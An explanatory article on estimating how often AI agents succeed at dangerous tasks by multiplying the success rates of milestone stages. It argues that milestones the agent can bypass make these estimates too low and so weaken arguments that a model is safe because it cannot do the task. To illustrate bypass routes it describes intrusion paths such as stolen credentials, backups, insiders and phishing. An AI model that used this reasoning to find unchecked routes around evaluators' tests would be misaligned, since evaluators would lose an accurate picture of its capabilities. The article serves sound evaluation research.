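# Milestones defined as states that every solution must pass, and what they do to estimates of AI task success

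## How milestones are used to estimate rare success

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it run commands, browse the web and work through a task in many steps. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff or outside evaluators often test whether an agent built on that model could complete a dangerous task, such as breaking into a company's network or copying itself onto rented servers. They want to know the end-to-end success rate, which is the share of complete runs from the start of the task in which the agent reaches the goal by any means. Even a very small rate can matter, but measuring one takes many runs. Evaluators therefore divide the task into stages at milestones, which are intermediate points where they record progress and from which they can test later stages. They then multiply the success rates of the stages to estimate the end-to-end rate.

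### The cost of whole runs

The obvious way to estimate a success rate is to run the task many times and count the successes. This gives the right answer on average, but an agent that succeeds with probability P needs about 1/P runs to produce a single success (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*), and one success is too few for a reliable estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate that an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 requires around a million samples, enough to see it about ten times. Their samples are text responses, which a model can produce in seconds, whereas a single agent run can take hours.

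Rates this low still matter because people use these models heavily. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, and at that volume a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance appears thousands of times daily. People will attempt a long agent task far less often, but anyone who wants the outcome can keep trying.

Suppose an agent completes a task once in 400 runs on average, and an evaluator is limited to 100 runs. She has a 78% chance of seeing no success and recording a rate of zero. If she sees a success, she will most likely see exactly one and record 1%, four times the true rate.

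### The product of stage rates

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way round this in 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. For a task on which no whole run succeeded, they started the agent at each of a series of ordered milestones, measured how often it reached the next one, and multiplied the results. With milestones M₁ to Mₙ, the last being the goal itself, the formula is:

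P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that the agent reaches the second milestone, given that it has reached the first. The factors are each much larger than their product, so a modest number of trials is enough to measure them. Multiplying the measured values gives the chained estimate.

The one-in-400 task could have two stages, each of which the agent passes once in 20 tries (1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400). Of 100 whole runs, about 95 end in the first stage and provide no data on the second. With roughly the same amount of computing, the evaluator can run the first stage 100 times and then the second stage 100 times, because each stage is only part of the task. The evaluator then multiplies the two pass rates to estimate the success rate. In ten million simulated repetitions of both procedures, this estimate had a variance 9.5 times lower than the estimate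 from whole runs. The typical error fell from about 0.5 percentage points, twice the success rate itself, to about 0.16, and the chance of an estimate of zero fell from 78% to about 1%.

Højmark and colleagues show that this holds beyond the example. With N trials, the variance of the whole-run estimate is p(1−p)/N, where p is the true success rate. With N trials at each stage, and stage rates p₁ to pₙ that multiply to p, the variance of the product is approximately (p²/N) × Σ(1/pᵢ − 1). Dividing both by p²/N gives 1/p − 1 for whole runs and Σ(1/pᵢ − 1) for milestones. By a generalised form of Bernoulli's inequality, the second is never larger than the first. In the example the two numbers are 399 and 38, a ratio of 10.5. The simulated ratio is a little lower because the formula leaves out some small cross terms, but the inequality still holds when they are included.

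By the same expression, most of the gain from adding milestones comes from the first one, which splits the task into two stages. If the overall rate stays at 1/400 and all stages are equally hard, the sum is 38 with two stages, about 14 with four, 9 with eight and 7 with sixteen.

### Where each stage begins

To test the second stage, the evaluator has to start the agent from a point where the first is already complete. Phuong and colleagues did this with a human-written "golden" solution. In their own experiments, Højmark and colleagues used the agent's earlier successes. They saved every run that had submitted a correct answer at the first milestone, along with the number of messages the agent had left, and began each second-stage trial from one of those runs, drawn at random.

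The choice of starting state affects the estimate. P(M₂ | M₁) is an average over the situations in which this agent reaches the first milestone, including its half-finished files and wrong turns. Drawing starting states from the agent's own successes at that milestone approximates this average. A human solution provides only one situation, which may be tidier than anything the agent would produce or arranged in a way that is hard for the agent to continue, so it can push the estimate up or down. However, it is available even when the agent has never passed the stage.

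The agent's own successes can also be too few to represent the states that pass the first stage. At a pass rate of 1 in 20, a hundred first-stage trials yield about five successes, and all hundred second-stage trials start from those five. If two of them happen to be unusually hard to continue from, the estimated second-stage pass rate will be too low, however many second-stage trials the evaluator adds. The variance formula treats the stage estimates as independent, so it understates the variance here.

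When the agent never passes some stage, multiplying the observed success rates gives zero, which is not a credible estimate. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation instead. For each stage, they started by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated on the observed runs. They reported the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% credible interval for the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines one case, a task called "Implement paper" with four milestones. Two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at every stage, and the reported bound was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed runs of the whole task, treated in the same way, would have given an upper bound of about 9%. Nearly all of the difference comes from multiplying across stages, so the low bound depends heavily on whether that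 multiplication is legitimate.

### The assumption behind the product

The formula is valid only if the agent must complete every milestone in the given order to solve the task. Højmark and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make it a formal condition of their model, requiring that the agent skips no milestone and that no alternative route exists. When the condition fails, the formula gives only the probability of succeeding by the planned route. A bypass, which is a successful run that misses at least one milestone, counts toward the true success rate but not toward the estimate.

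Older methods of the same family do not face this problem. Statisticians have estimated the probabilities of rare events as products of conditional probabilities since the 1950s, a method called multilevel splitting, and engineers use a relative called subset simulation to estimate how often structures fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies such a method to language models. It gives each sample a numerical score, defines the rare event as a score above some high threshold, and sets a series of lower thresholds as milestones. Any sample above the top threshold is also above all the others, so no sample can skip a milestone. An evaluator who writes "installs the software" as a milestone has no such guarantee, because it may be possible to succeed at the task without installing the software.

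Højmark and colleagues suggested a different technique, weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues have since applied to text generation. They generate many responses in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how promising they look. They then copy responses in sparse groups and remove some from crowded ones, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The final estimate is the sum of the weights of the responses in which the rare event occurred. This estimate is right on average however the groups are drawn, so a badly chosen measure of progress reduces precision but doesn't introduce the bias that a badly chosen milestone does. Extending the technique to agents would be harder than applying it to text, because it would mean duplicating an agent's whole working environment as well as its text.

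### Actions and states

If evaluators keep the product, their estimate depends heavily on what they define as a milestone. An action milestone requires the agent to take prescribed actions. For an agent booking a flight, these could be calling the airline's search tool and then the booking tool with the right parameters. A state milestone is met when a condition holds, however it came about, such as when a reservation in the customer's name exists in the airline's database.

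*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and only a check of the database will catch this. A milestone that requires a particular tool call can also fail a successful run, such as one in which the agent books through the airline's website instead. Anthropic reports that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls proved too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not foreseen. It generally recommends grading what the agent produced over the path it took. In one flight-booking test, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a better solution for the customer through a loophole in the airline's policy, but failed the test as written.

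That advice mostly concerns the end of a task, where the goal is itself a state. A chained estimate also needs states in the middle. For the flight, one might be that the airline holds a valid payment card for the customer. A run can reach that state whether the customer typed in the number or the agent found it in a saved profile, so the estimate counts runs that a milestone defined as an action would have excluded. But a booking paid for with a voucher never reaches it. Defining a milestone as a state lets more routes count, but not necessarily all of them. To include them all, the milestone has to be a bottleneck state, one that every possible route passes through.

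### Why a low estimate is the more dangerous error

If the stage rates are accurate, an estimate that misses some routes is too low, and Højmark and colleagues found underestimation in their experiments. How much this matters depends on how people use the estimate. They often use it to support an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous task.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard form. A red team, whose members take the attacker's side, lists strategies by which a user or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out the strategies. Developers show that the model fails these tasks even after extra training aimed at them, and argue that it will continue to fail them while in use. The conclusion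 has to hold in any realistic setting, including on an unmonitored server with ample computing power. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Centre for the Governance of AI and UK AI Safety Institute, 2024) sets out the same progression for cyberattacks, from risk models to proxy tasks to test results.

When developers claim that a model fails at a dangerous task, underestimating its success rate helps their case. Clymer and colleagues want the probability of catastrophe to fall below an agreed threshold, such as 0.1%. Suppose an evaluator applied the same limit to success on a single dangerous task. An agent that succeeds once in 400 runs, or 0.25% of the time, is over the limit. But if the planned milestones capture only a third of its successful runs, the chained estimate is about 0.08% and the agent passes. Running more trials narrows the interval around 0.08%, which makes the wrong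 figure look more precise.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct evidence of inability, which comes from testing the dangerous action itself, from indirect evidence, which shows that the model lacks some skill the action is assumed to require. A chained estimate resembles direct evidence because it ends in a success rate for the whole task. But like indirect evidence, it depends on an assumption of necessity, in this case that the task cannot be completed without passing every milestone. The same problem affects the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues want developers to demonstrate, partly by measuring performance on component tasks, because failure on a component is reassuring only to the extent that the dangerous task requires that component.

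Overestimates also do harm, and Parulekar and Liu list false alarms and wasted auditing effort among their effects. But overestimates are easier to discover than underestimates. A developer who thinks an estimate is too high can investigate further, though this takes resources. An estimate that is too low gives everyone a reason to stop looking. Clymer and colleagues observe that showing that a model lacks a capability is already harder than showing that it has one.

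Statisticians can build a preference for overestimates into the way they score estimates. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, a standard penalty for errors in small probabilities, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is nearly five times as large as for one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu found that the choice of penalty could reverse the ranking of two methods for estimating how often small language models produce a given rare word or word fragment. When both kinds of error were penalized about equally, their own method did better in two of three models and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates were penalized heavily, a rival method that tended to overestimate could do better. They suggest that overestimation may be preferable in audits of catastrophic risk, whereas a bypassed milestone biases estimates downward.

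## When a state is truly unavoidable

A chained estimate counts all of an agent's successes only if every milestone is a bottleneck state. Two older fields have exact definitions of such states. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, use the term "landmark" for a state that every successful sequence passes through. Reliability engineers list the combinations of faults that can bring down a system, then work out which faults would have to be prevented. Both methods give a definite answer when the list of possible actions or faults is complete. Nobody has such a list for an attack on a real organisation, so an evaluator has to rely on arguments that no other route exists, some of which are much stronger than others.

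### Landmarks

A planning task consists of the facts that are true at the start, the facts that must be true at the end (the goal), and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is taken, and makes some facts true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) defines a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every plan. Formally, L is a landmark if, for every plan a₁, …, aₙ, there is some i from 0 to n such that L is true after the first i actions.

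Under this definition, the starting facts and the goal facts are always landmarks. If a task has no valid plan, every fact is a landmark, because no plan avoids it. Calling a state unavoidable is therefore informative only if the task has a valid plan.

Richter and Westphal (2010), in *The LAMA Planner*, give the example of a box that has to travel from one city to another. Trucks drive only within a city, and planes fly between airports. If the first city has one airport and there is one plane, then "the box is at the airport" and "the box is in the plane" are both landmarks. With a second plane, neither "in plane 1" nor "in plane 2" is a landmark, but the box must still be in one of them at some point. A set of facts of which at least one must hold at some point in every plan is called a disjunctive landmark. When solutions can take different routes, a milestone must likewise include the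 alternatives, or the estimate will leave some routes out.

If a route avoids a milestone, an evaluator can repair the milestone by adding a state from that route as an alternative. Reaching the milestone then gives less information about what the agent has achieved. *A Hybrid LP-RPG Heuristic for Modelling Numeric Resource Flows in Planning* (2014) describes disjunctive landmarks as less informative than single facts, and notes that they often arise from symmetry, as with the two planes. Symmetric alternatives do little harm, because the rest of the journey is the same in either plane. But an intruder who has a password has quite different work left to do from one who has an encrypted backup. The number of combinations also grows exponentially, which is why Richter and Westphal's program is limited to sets of up to four facts of the same type.

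### The removal test

One way to test whether a fact is a landmark is to delete every action that makes it true and check whether the goal is still reachable. If it isn't, every plan must include one of the deleted actions and therefore pass through the fact. Starting and goal facts need no test. The payment card in the earlier flight example fails this test because a customer with a voucher can still book.

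The evaluator may reject a good milestone because she doesn't recognise that some action produces the state. She may also accept a bad one if she overlooks an action that reaches the goal without passing through the state. Only the second mistake makes the estimate miss successful runs, and it is easier to make because all it takes is not thinking of that action.

Even with a complete list of actions, the test can be very hard. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and no known method solves one in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the number of states to consider. A task with 100 true-or-false facts has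 up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, and many individual tasks are easy.

The proof helps explain why it is hard to show that a state is necessary. Hoffmann and colleagues take any planning task and add a bypass to it. At the start, the planner can either begin the original task or take the bypass, which leads to the goal through a new fact L. If the original task has a solution, the planner can reach the goal without L. Otherwise, every plan must go through L, which makes L a landmark. So anyone who could always tell whether L is a landmark could also always tell whether the original task is impossible.

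If every intruder must obtain credentials, then no attack can work without them. An evaluator who uses "holds working credentials" as a milestone is therefore making an inability argument about every other route, usually without testing any of them. Her estimate doesn't require those routes to be impossible. It will be roughly right if the agent rarely succeeds by them compared with the planned route. But the logic of the task cannot establish this, because it depends on how the agent behaves.

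### Why planners settle for some of the landmarks

A planning program looks for landmarks to save time, so it needs a test that won't take longer than the planning itself. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore use a simplified version of the task in which actions never make a fact false. Once a door is open it stays open, and money remains available after it is spent. The program starts with the initial facts and repeatedly adds everything that the available actions can make true until nothing new appears, which takes polynomial time.

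The simplified task is never harder than the real one. So if removing every action that produces L puts the goal out of reach in the simplified task, the goal is also out of reach without those actions in the real task, and L is a landmark. But the test can miss some landmarks. Suppose an intruder has a one-time login code and has to log in to two servers. He needs a second code, but in the simplified task the first one still works after he uses it, so the test doesn't identify getting a second code as a landmark.

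*The More the Merrier* (Gusmao, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2020) compared several methods for finding landmarks on a large set of standard planning problems. Four practical methods found between 19 and 24 landmarks per problem on average, while a check of every fact found 37. Like the other methods, that check used the simplified task, so the true average may be higher than 37.

Richter and Westphal observe that practical methods either miss some landmarks or wrongly identify facts as landmarks. An evaluator who misses a landmark only loses one opportunity to divide the task, but if she accepts a false one, her estimate leaves out successful runs. The simplified removal test can miss landmarks but doesn't accept false ones.

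Hoffmann and colleagues give an example of how the second kind arises. A traveller wants to get from town A to town D, either by a road through E or by a longer one through B and C. Their program works backwards from the goal and looks only at the earliest actions that could achieve each fact. The road through E reaches D first, so the program makes "at E" a candidate landmark. It then applies the simplified removal test, finds the longer road, and discards the candidate. An evaluator who takes milestones from a single human solution has generated candidates in much the same way and still has to test them.

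Order matters too, because the chained estimate requires the agent to reach the milestones in sequence. Hoffmann and colleagues distinguish orders that every plan obeys from "reasonable" orders, which only save effort. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, placing the larger discs first is a reasonable order. But the player has to put smaller discs in position, move them away and put them back again, so a program forced to follow the reasonable order would find no solution. An order that looks sensible can therefore be wrong even when each milestone is a landmark.

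All of these methods take the list of actions as given. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) covers the case where the modeller is unsure about some of the actions' preconditions and effects. The landmarks a program identifies then depend on which possible effects it assumes will occur. An evaluator of real attacks may also be unaware that some actions exist.

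### Cut sets and path sets

Reliability engineers start from a failure and work backwards to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the nuclear industry, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) updated it for NASA. An engineer writes the unwanted outcome, or top event, at the top of a diagram and its immediate causes below it, connected by an AND gate if all of them must occur or an OR gate if one is enough. She then does the same for each cause until she reaches basic events, such as a pump failing, that she does not break down further.

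A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that together bring about the top event. A minimal path set is a smallest set whose joint absence guarantees that the top event does not occur. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate both with a water system in which two pumps feed one valve, and either pump alone can supply enough water. The flow stops if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail. With V for the valve failing, P₁ and P₂ for the pumps failing, + for "or" and · for "and", this gives:

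no flow = V + P₁ · P₂

The minimal cut sets are {V} and {P₁, P₂}. To find the path sets, an engineer replaces each event with its absence and swaps "and" with "or":

flow = (not V) · (not P₁ + not P₂)

Multiplying this out gives two minimal path sets, {V, P₁} and {V, P₂}. Water flows as long as the valve and at least one pump work.

Each path set contains at least one event from every cut set, because otherwise all the events in some cut set could still occur and cause the failure. Mathematicians call a set with this property a hitting set, and the minimal path sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cut sets. Because of this duality, either list determines the other.

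An attack tree is the same kind of diagram with an attacker's goal at the top. A minimal cut set is then an attack with no unnecessary steps, and a minimal path set is a set of steps that a defender could block to stop every attack in the tree, with no unnecessary blocks. A bottleneck appears in every minimal cut set, so it forms a path set by itself. A disjunctive milestone corresponds to a path set with several members, because every attack must include at least one of them.

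The term "cut set" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. In graph theory, it is a set of points or connections whose removal separates the start from the goal. Richter and Westphal use this idea to find landmarks. They draw a graph of the places a box can be, remove one place, and check whether the start and the destination are still connected. In a fault tree, a cut set is a combination of failures that is sufficient to cause the top event. The name makes sense for a water system, where those failures cut off the flow. In an attack tree, the top event is the attacker's success, so a cut set is a complete attack and the chokepoints are in the path sets.

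*Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) analyses an attack tree for contaminating a city's water. The attacker can gain access to the control system by getting a privileged user to click a malicious link or by using a rigged USB device. "Gains access" is a state milestone, since either method achieves it, while "the user clicks the link" is an action milestone. One of the paper's queries is whether a successful attack requires the click. Gaining access does not require it, because the attacker can use the USB device instead, but the attacker might need the same click for another part of the attack, such as stealing a password. The query therefore has to cover every successful attack in the whole tree.

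An analyst who has the complete list of minimal attacks can easily find the bottlenecks, which are the steps that all the attacks share. Finding a small disjunctive milestone can be much harder. *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) studies the same structure in security protocols, the fixed message exchanges that computers use to verify each other's identity and agree on secret keys. It looks for the smallest collections of assumptions that make a protocol secure, such as the assumption that a certain key remains secret. Each attack has a set of assumptions, any one of which would rule it out, so a sufficient collection must include at least one assumption from every attack's set. The smallest such collections are called minimal hitting sets. Deciding whether at most k assumptions are enough is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

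Missing routes are usually a bigger problem than computing the bottlenecks. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree includes only the faults the analyst considers realistic. A route the analyst left out may therefore avoid a bottleneck in the tree.

### A protected file

Suppose a company keeps a confidential file on its internal network, and an evaluator wants to estimate how often an agent could obtain and read it. She knows of two routes. The agent can get network access and then use an employee's credentials to open the file. Or it can get network access, find an encrypted backup copy on a less protected machine, and decrypt it with a key. With N for network access, C for credentials, B for the backup copy and K for the key:

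file read = N · C + N · B · K = N · (C + B · K)

Network access is on both routes, so it is a bottleneck. If the evaluator deletes every action that provides it, no route remains. Credentials are not a bottleneck, because the backup route works without them. "Credentials or backup copy" and "credentials or key" are both valid disjunctive milestones, because every route includes at least one item from each pair.

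She can use network access as her first milestone and "credentials or backup copy" as her second only if the agent must reach them in that order. But the agent might obtain an employee's password before it gets into the network. She can allow for this by defining the second milestone as having obtained both network access and either credentials or the backup copy, in any order. Every successful run then reaches the second milestone no earlier than the first.

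Now suppose an employee is willing to hand over a readable copy of the file. This third route shares no step with the others:

| Known routes | Single bottlenecks | Smallest disjunctive milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Network access and credentials; network access, backup copy and key | Network access | Credentials or backup copy; credentials or key |
| The same two routes, and an insider who hands over the file | None | Network access or insider; credentials, backup copy or insider; credentials, key or insider |

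No single intermediate state is now unavoidable. The old disjunctive milestones also fail, so the evaluator has to add the insider to each.

The bottlenecks are the states that all routes have in common, so a newly discovered route can remove bottlenecks from the list but never add one. An evaluator with an incomplete list of routes will therefore find every real bottleneck among the states she considers, but may also mistake some avoidable states for bottlenecks. One route that bypasses a state shows that it is avoidable, however many other routes pass through it. The theory treats rare and common routes alike, although a route that the agent almost never takes may have little effect on the estimate.

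### Grounds for calling a state unavoidable

The evaluator cannot check every route in the real world, so she needs a reason to believe that they all pass through the milestone. These reasons differ in how much would have to change, or how wrong she would have to be, for a route to avoid it.

A milestone is most certain when it follows from the definition of the goal. If the goal is for an outsider to have a readable copy of the file, then every success includes a moment at which a readable copy is outside the company, whatever methods an attacker discovers. But the goal itself may be defined incorrectly. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts define the top event incorrectly surprisingly often, for instance because they did not check with the person who will use the results. Suppose the company is really worried that a competitor will learn the price it plans to bid for a contract.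 An employee who has read the file can tell the competitor the price over the phone. The harm can therefore occur without the milestone, even though the milestone is still necessary for obtaining the file.

Milestones that follow from the definition of the goal also tend to be of little use, because they come so late. Suppose the agent from the previous section, which completes its task once in 400 runs, always succeeds once it reaches the milestone. The first stage then also has a success rate of 1 in 400, so measuring it takes as many runs as measuring the whole task. Milestones save the most effort in the middle of a task, where there is usually weaker reason to think that every solution must pass them.

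Physical necessity is nearly as strong. A group cannot release a virus that it does not possess, whether it grew the virus, bought it or stole it. New science is unlikely to change this, but the group could persuade someone else to release the virus and so cause the harm without ever possessing it. "Someone involved in the attack possesses the virus" is therefore a more reliable milestone.

Some states are necessary because the attacker needs a piece of information. An intruder who has only an encrypted backup needs the key to read it, as long as the encryption is sound and no readable copy exists elsewhere. The second condition often fails first, since a program has to decrypt a file to use it and may leave the contents in memory.

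Mittal and Thakkar show how easy it is to misjudge what information an attack requires. In their example, a computer B checks that it is talking to A by sending a random number, which A signs with a secret key and returns. An impostor without A's key can still pass this check if B repeats a number, by replaying A's earlier reply. No attack works if A's key stays secret and B never repeats a number, so an attacker needs either A's key or a repeated number. Some attacks also use B's key, but a simpler version works without it.

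A similar mistake affected Kerberos, a widely deployed protocol for logging in to computer networks. In 2005, researchers found a flaw in its PKINIT extension. As Mittal and Thakkar recount, an insider could pass on another user's login request under his own identity and learn the keys meant to protect that user's session. The cryptography's apparent guarantee that only the intended user could obtain those keys depended on how the protocol combined the messages. A claim of informational necessity is therefore only as reliable as the analysis of the particular system, including its implementation.

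A closed test environment can also make a state unavoidable. The evaluator decides which machines, accounts and tools exist, so she comes closer than anyone else to having the full list of actions that the removal test requires. She can also block the state and see whether agents still succeed. Her conclusion could still be wrong if the environment has a flaw she missed, such as a password left in a configuration file or a software bug that lets the agent reach the machine running the test.

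Even if an AI can't get around the limits of a test environment, those limits make a state necessary only inside the test. Network access is a true bottleneck in a simulated company without employees, and a chained estimate based on it can be accurate for that company. But in the real company, an employee might hand over the file. The limits of a test environment therefore support claims about the world less strongly than physical necessity does, even though an evaluator may be more certain of those limits within the test.

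An institutional gate is a rule that someone enforces, such as a cloud provider's requirement that customers verify their identity before renting a server. The agent may be able to avoid it without any technical advance. It could use a provider that does not check, or take over a verified customer's account. An employee might make an exception, or the provider might drop the rule. In the protected file example, network access was a bottleneck only as long as every employee followed the company's rule against giving the file to outsiders.

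Defining the milestone as a state helps with some of these cases. For example, "controls a verified account" covers the use of a stolen account, which "completes the identity check" would miss. But neither covers the use of a provider that has no check, so the evaluator would have to show that all suitable providers enforce the rule. She would also have to recheck this periodically, because institutions change much faster than physical constraints.

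The weakest reason to call a state unavoidable is that attackers usually pass through it. Much of the evidence for what attackers usually do comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of their observed behaviour. It divides attacks into tactics, which are intermediate goals such as getting data out of a network, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. *How hard can it be* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the database to estimate how likely an attacker is to use each technique for a given tactic. In a hypothetical example from the paper, one technique appears in 77% of the campaigns that gained access to credentials and another appears in 2%. A company with limited resources would sensibly defend against the first technique first. But 23% of those campaigns gained credentials without it, so it is not necessary.

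Even a technique that appeared in every recorded campaign might only be the easiest one available, and attackers could switch to another if it stopped working. The records are also incomplete, because they contain only attacks that someone noticed and made public, and a route that avoids the usual steps may also avoid the usual means of detection. When evaluators use the phases of the "kill chain", a standard list of the stages of an intrusion, as milestones, those phases may also be avoidable, because an agent has no reason to follow them if another route is easier for it.

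## Writing and checking a milestone as a required state

Even when an evaluator cannot prove that a milestone is a bottleneck state, she can write one that is much harder to bypass than a prescribed action, and look for bypasses before she multiplies any rates. One way to do this has eight steps:

1. State the goal as a condition that either holds or does not hold at the end of a run.
2. List every known route to the goal, including any that agents have already taken.
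3. Find the states that all of these routes pass through.
4. If the routes share no useful state, write a disjunctive milestone with at least one state from each route.
5. Phrase the milestone as a condition that she can check in the environment, without relying on the agent's own report.
6. Require an order between milestones only where the task forces one.
7. Block the state in the test environment and see whether agents still succeed.
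8. Save the states in which agents actually reach the milestone, and start the next stage from those.

If an agent succeeds in spite of the block, she adds its route to the list and looks again for what the routes share.

### A Bitcoin wallet

In a harmless task from Phuong and colleagues' tests, the agent sets up a Bitcoin wallet. The three milestones are to download the software, create a wallet and generate an address for receiving money. Downloading the software is an action that an agent can avoid, even though the milestones seem safe because it is hard to think of another order for them.

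An agent that can program can create a working address without downloading a wallet program. Wallet software mainly manages keys. A private key is a random whole number of up to 78 digits, and whoever knows it can spend the money at the matching address. A fixed calculation turns the key into the address. The agent can write the code for this itself or use a cryptography library already on the machine. A chained estimate that starts with the download does not count the agent's success.

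To rewrite the task in terms of states, the evaluator starts with the goal. One possible state is that the agent holds a valid private key and the matching address, which she can check by recomputing the address from the key. But tutorials often print sample keys with their addresses, and an agent that copied a pair would pass even though any other reader of the tutorial could take the money. She could instead require that only the agent can spend money sent to the address, but that would exclude an agent that opens an account with an exchange, a company that holds the keys for its customers. If she wants to know whether the agent could pay for a server, an exchange account is as good as a wallet, so the goal should be that the agent can receive and spend money.

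| Route | Downloads wallet software | Holds a private key | Can receive and spend money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own code or an installed library | No | Yes | Yes |
| Account with an exchange | No | No | Yes |

If an account with an exchange doesn't count, every known route includes the state "holds a private key". If it does count, the routes share only the goal, and the evaluator needs a disjunctive milestone, such as "holds a private key that nobody else knows, or controls an account with an exchange".

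### What a broader state costs

"Can receive and spend money" covers all three routes, but it is the goal itself, so it doesn't divide the task. "Holds a private key" can come too early. Almost any random number of the right length is a valid key, so an agent that writes its own code reaches this milestone as soon as it generates one, with most of the programming still to do. An agent that uses a wallet program reaches the same milestone when the program is installed and running, with little left to do.

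This problem is general because all routes begin in the same situation and end with the same condition. As the evaluator lists more routes, the states common to all of them tend to be closer to the start or the goal.

A milestone reduces the variance of the estimate less when it divides the task more unevenly. For the earlier agent that succeeds once in 400 runs, a milestone that splits the task into two stages of 1 in 20 reduces the variance by a factor of 10.5. If 1 run in 100 reaches the milestone and 1 in 4 succeeds from there, the same formula gives a factor of 3.9. At 1 in 200 and 1 in 2, the factor is 2. A milestone that divides the task unevenly can therefore still be worth using. The evaluator can make up for the lost precision by running more trials, but more trials can't correct for a route that the milestone excludes.

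A disjunctive milestone can sit in the middle of every route the evaluator has listed, but it covers only those routes. A single broad state, such as "holds a private key", also covers ways of getting a key that she has never thought of. She may reasonably prefer the broad state to a longer list of alternatives, even when it divides the task less evenly.

### Checking the condition in the environment

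As in the flight-booking example, the most reliable way to check a milestone is to inspect the environment. Benchmarks such as τ-bench and AppWorld do this at the end of a task by checking the final contents of a database, as *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) notes. Inspecting the environment in the middle of a task is harder, so designers often check the agent's actions instead.

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, mix the two. In one of their tasks, a user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

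- The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
- The agent calls the contact-search tool with the correct arguments.
- The agent calls the message-sending tool with the correct arguments.
- The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

The two database conditions are states, and the two tool calls are actions. Cellular service is a bottleneck within the simulation because the sending tool returns an error without it. The contact search may not be one, because the agent could ask the user for the number if the user knows it. The evaluator could replace the search with a state, such as "the agent has the recipient's number", but she would then need to find evidence of that state in the conversation.

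When a state leaves no clear trace in a database, designers often use a language model to judge whether it has been reached. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides tasks for teams of agents into deliberately broad milestones, based on outlines that people or language models write. A language model monitors the run and decides when the team has reached each one. In a research task, a team can reach a milestone by completing a set of five key questions for a proposal or by improving an earlier set. Broad wording lets more routes count, but it doesn't specify what an agent should be given when an evaluator starts it from that milestone. This causes little trouble in *MultiAgentBench*, which uses milestones to score how much each agent contributed, but a chained estimate needs a more definite state.

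*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives its judge stricter instructions and uses milestones to measure whether a change to a failed run brought it closer to success. A language model condenses a human solution into at most five milestones, each stating an action and its result without naming particular tools. A judging model then reads the log of a run and marks a milestone as achieved only if there is clear evidence that the intended result occurred. It also judges whether the agents tried a path that the milestones do not imply, whether that path was a reasonable way to solve the task, and whether it worked.

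An evaluator could use those three questions to find bypasses. A run that reached the goal without passing a milestone took a route that her estimate leaves out. But a model that reads only the log may accept an agent's false claim or overlook something the agent did without mentioning it, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can be biased. The judge is better suited to picking out runs for a closer look, after which the evaluator can check the files, accounts or databases directly.

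### Allowing every order that the task allows

In the text-message task, the agent may search for the contact before or after turning on cellular service, but must do both before sending the message. Lu and colleagues represent this as a partial order, which specifies that some milestones must come before others and leaves the rest of the order open. To score a run, their program compares each turn of the conversation with each milestone and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It then looks for the assignment of turns to milestones that gives the highest average similarity the partial order allows. The agent can therefore take detours or correct mistakes and still receive full credit.

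For a chained estimate, the evaluator can combine the two unordered milestones into one, as in the protected file example. The first stage then ends when service is on and the agent has the number, and the second ends when the message is in the database.

One of Phuong and colleagues' tasks needed the same treatment. Its milestones put signing up for a data service before installing Flask, a program library for building websites, although neither step depends on the other. Read strictly, the milestones would exclude an agent that installs Flask first.

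### Candidates from one solution, or from several plans

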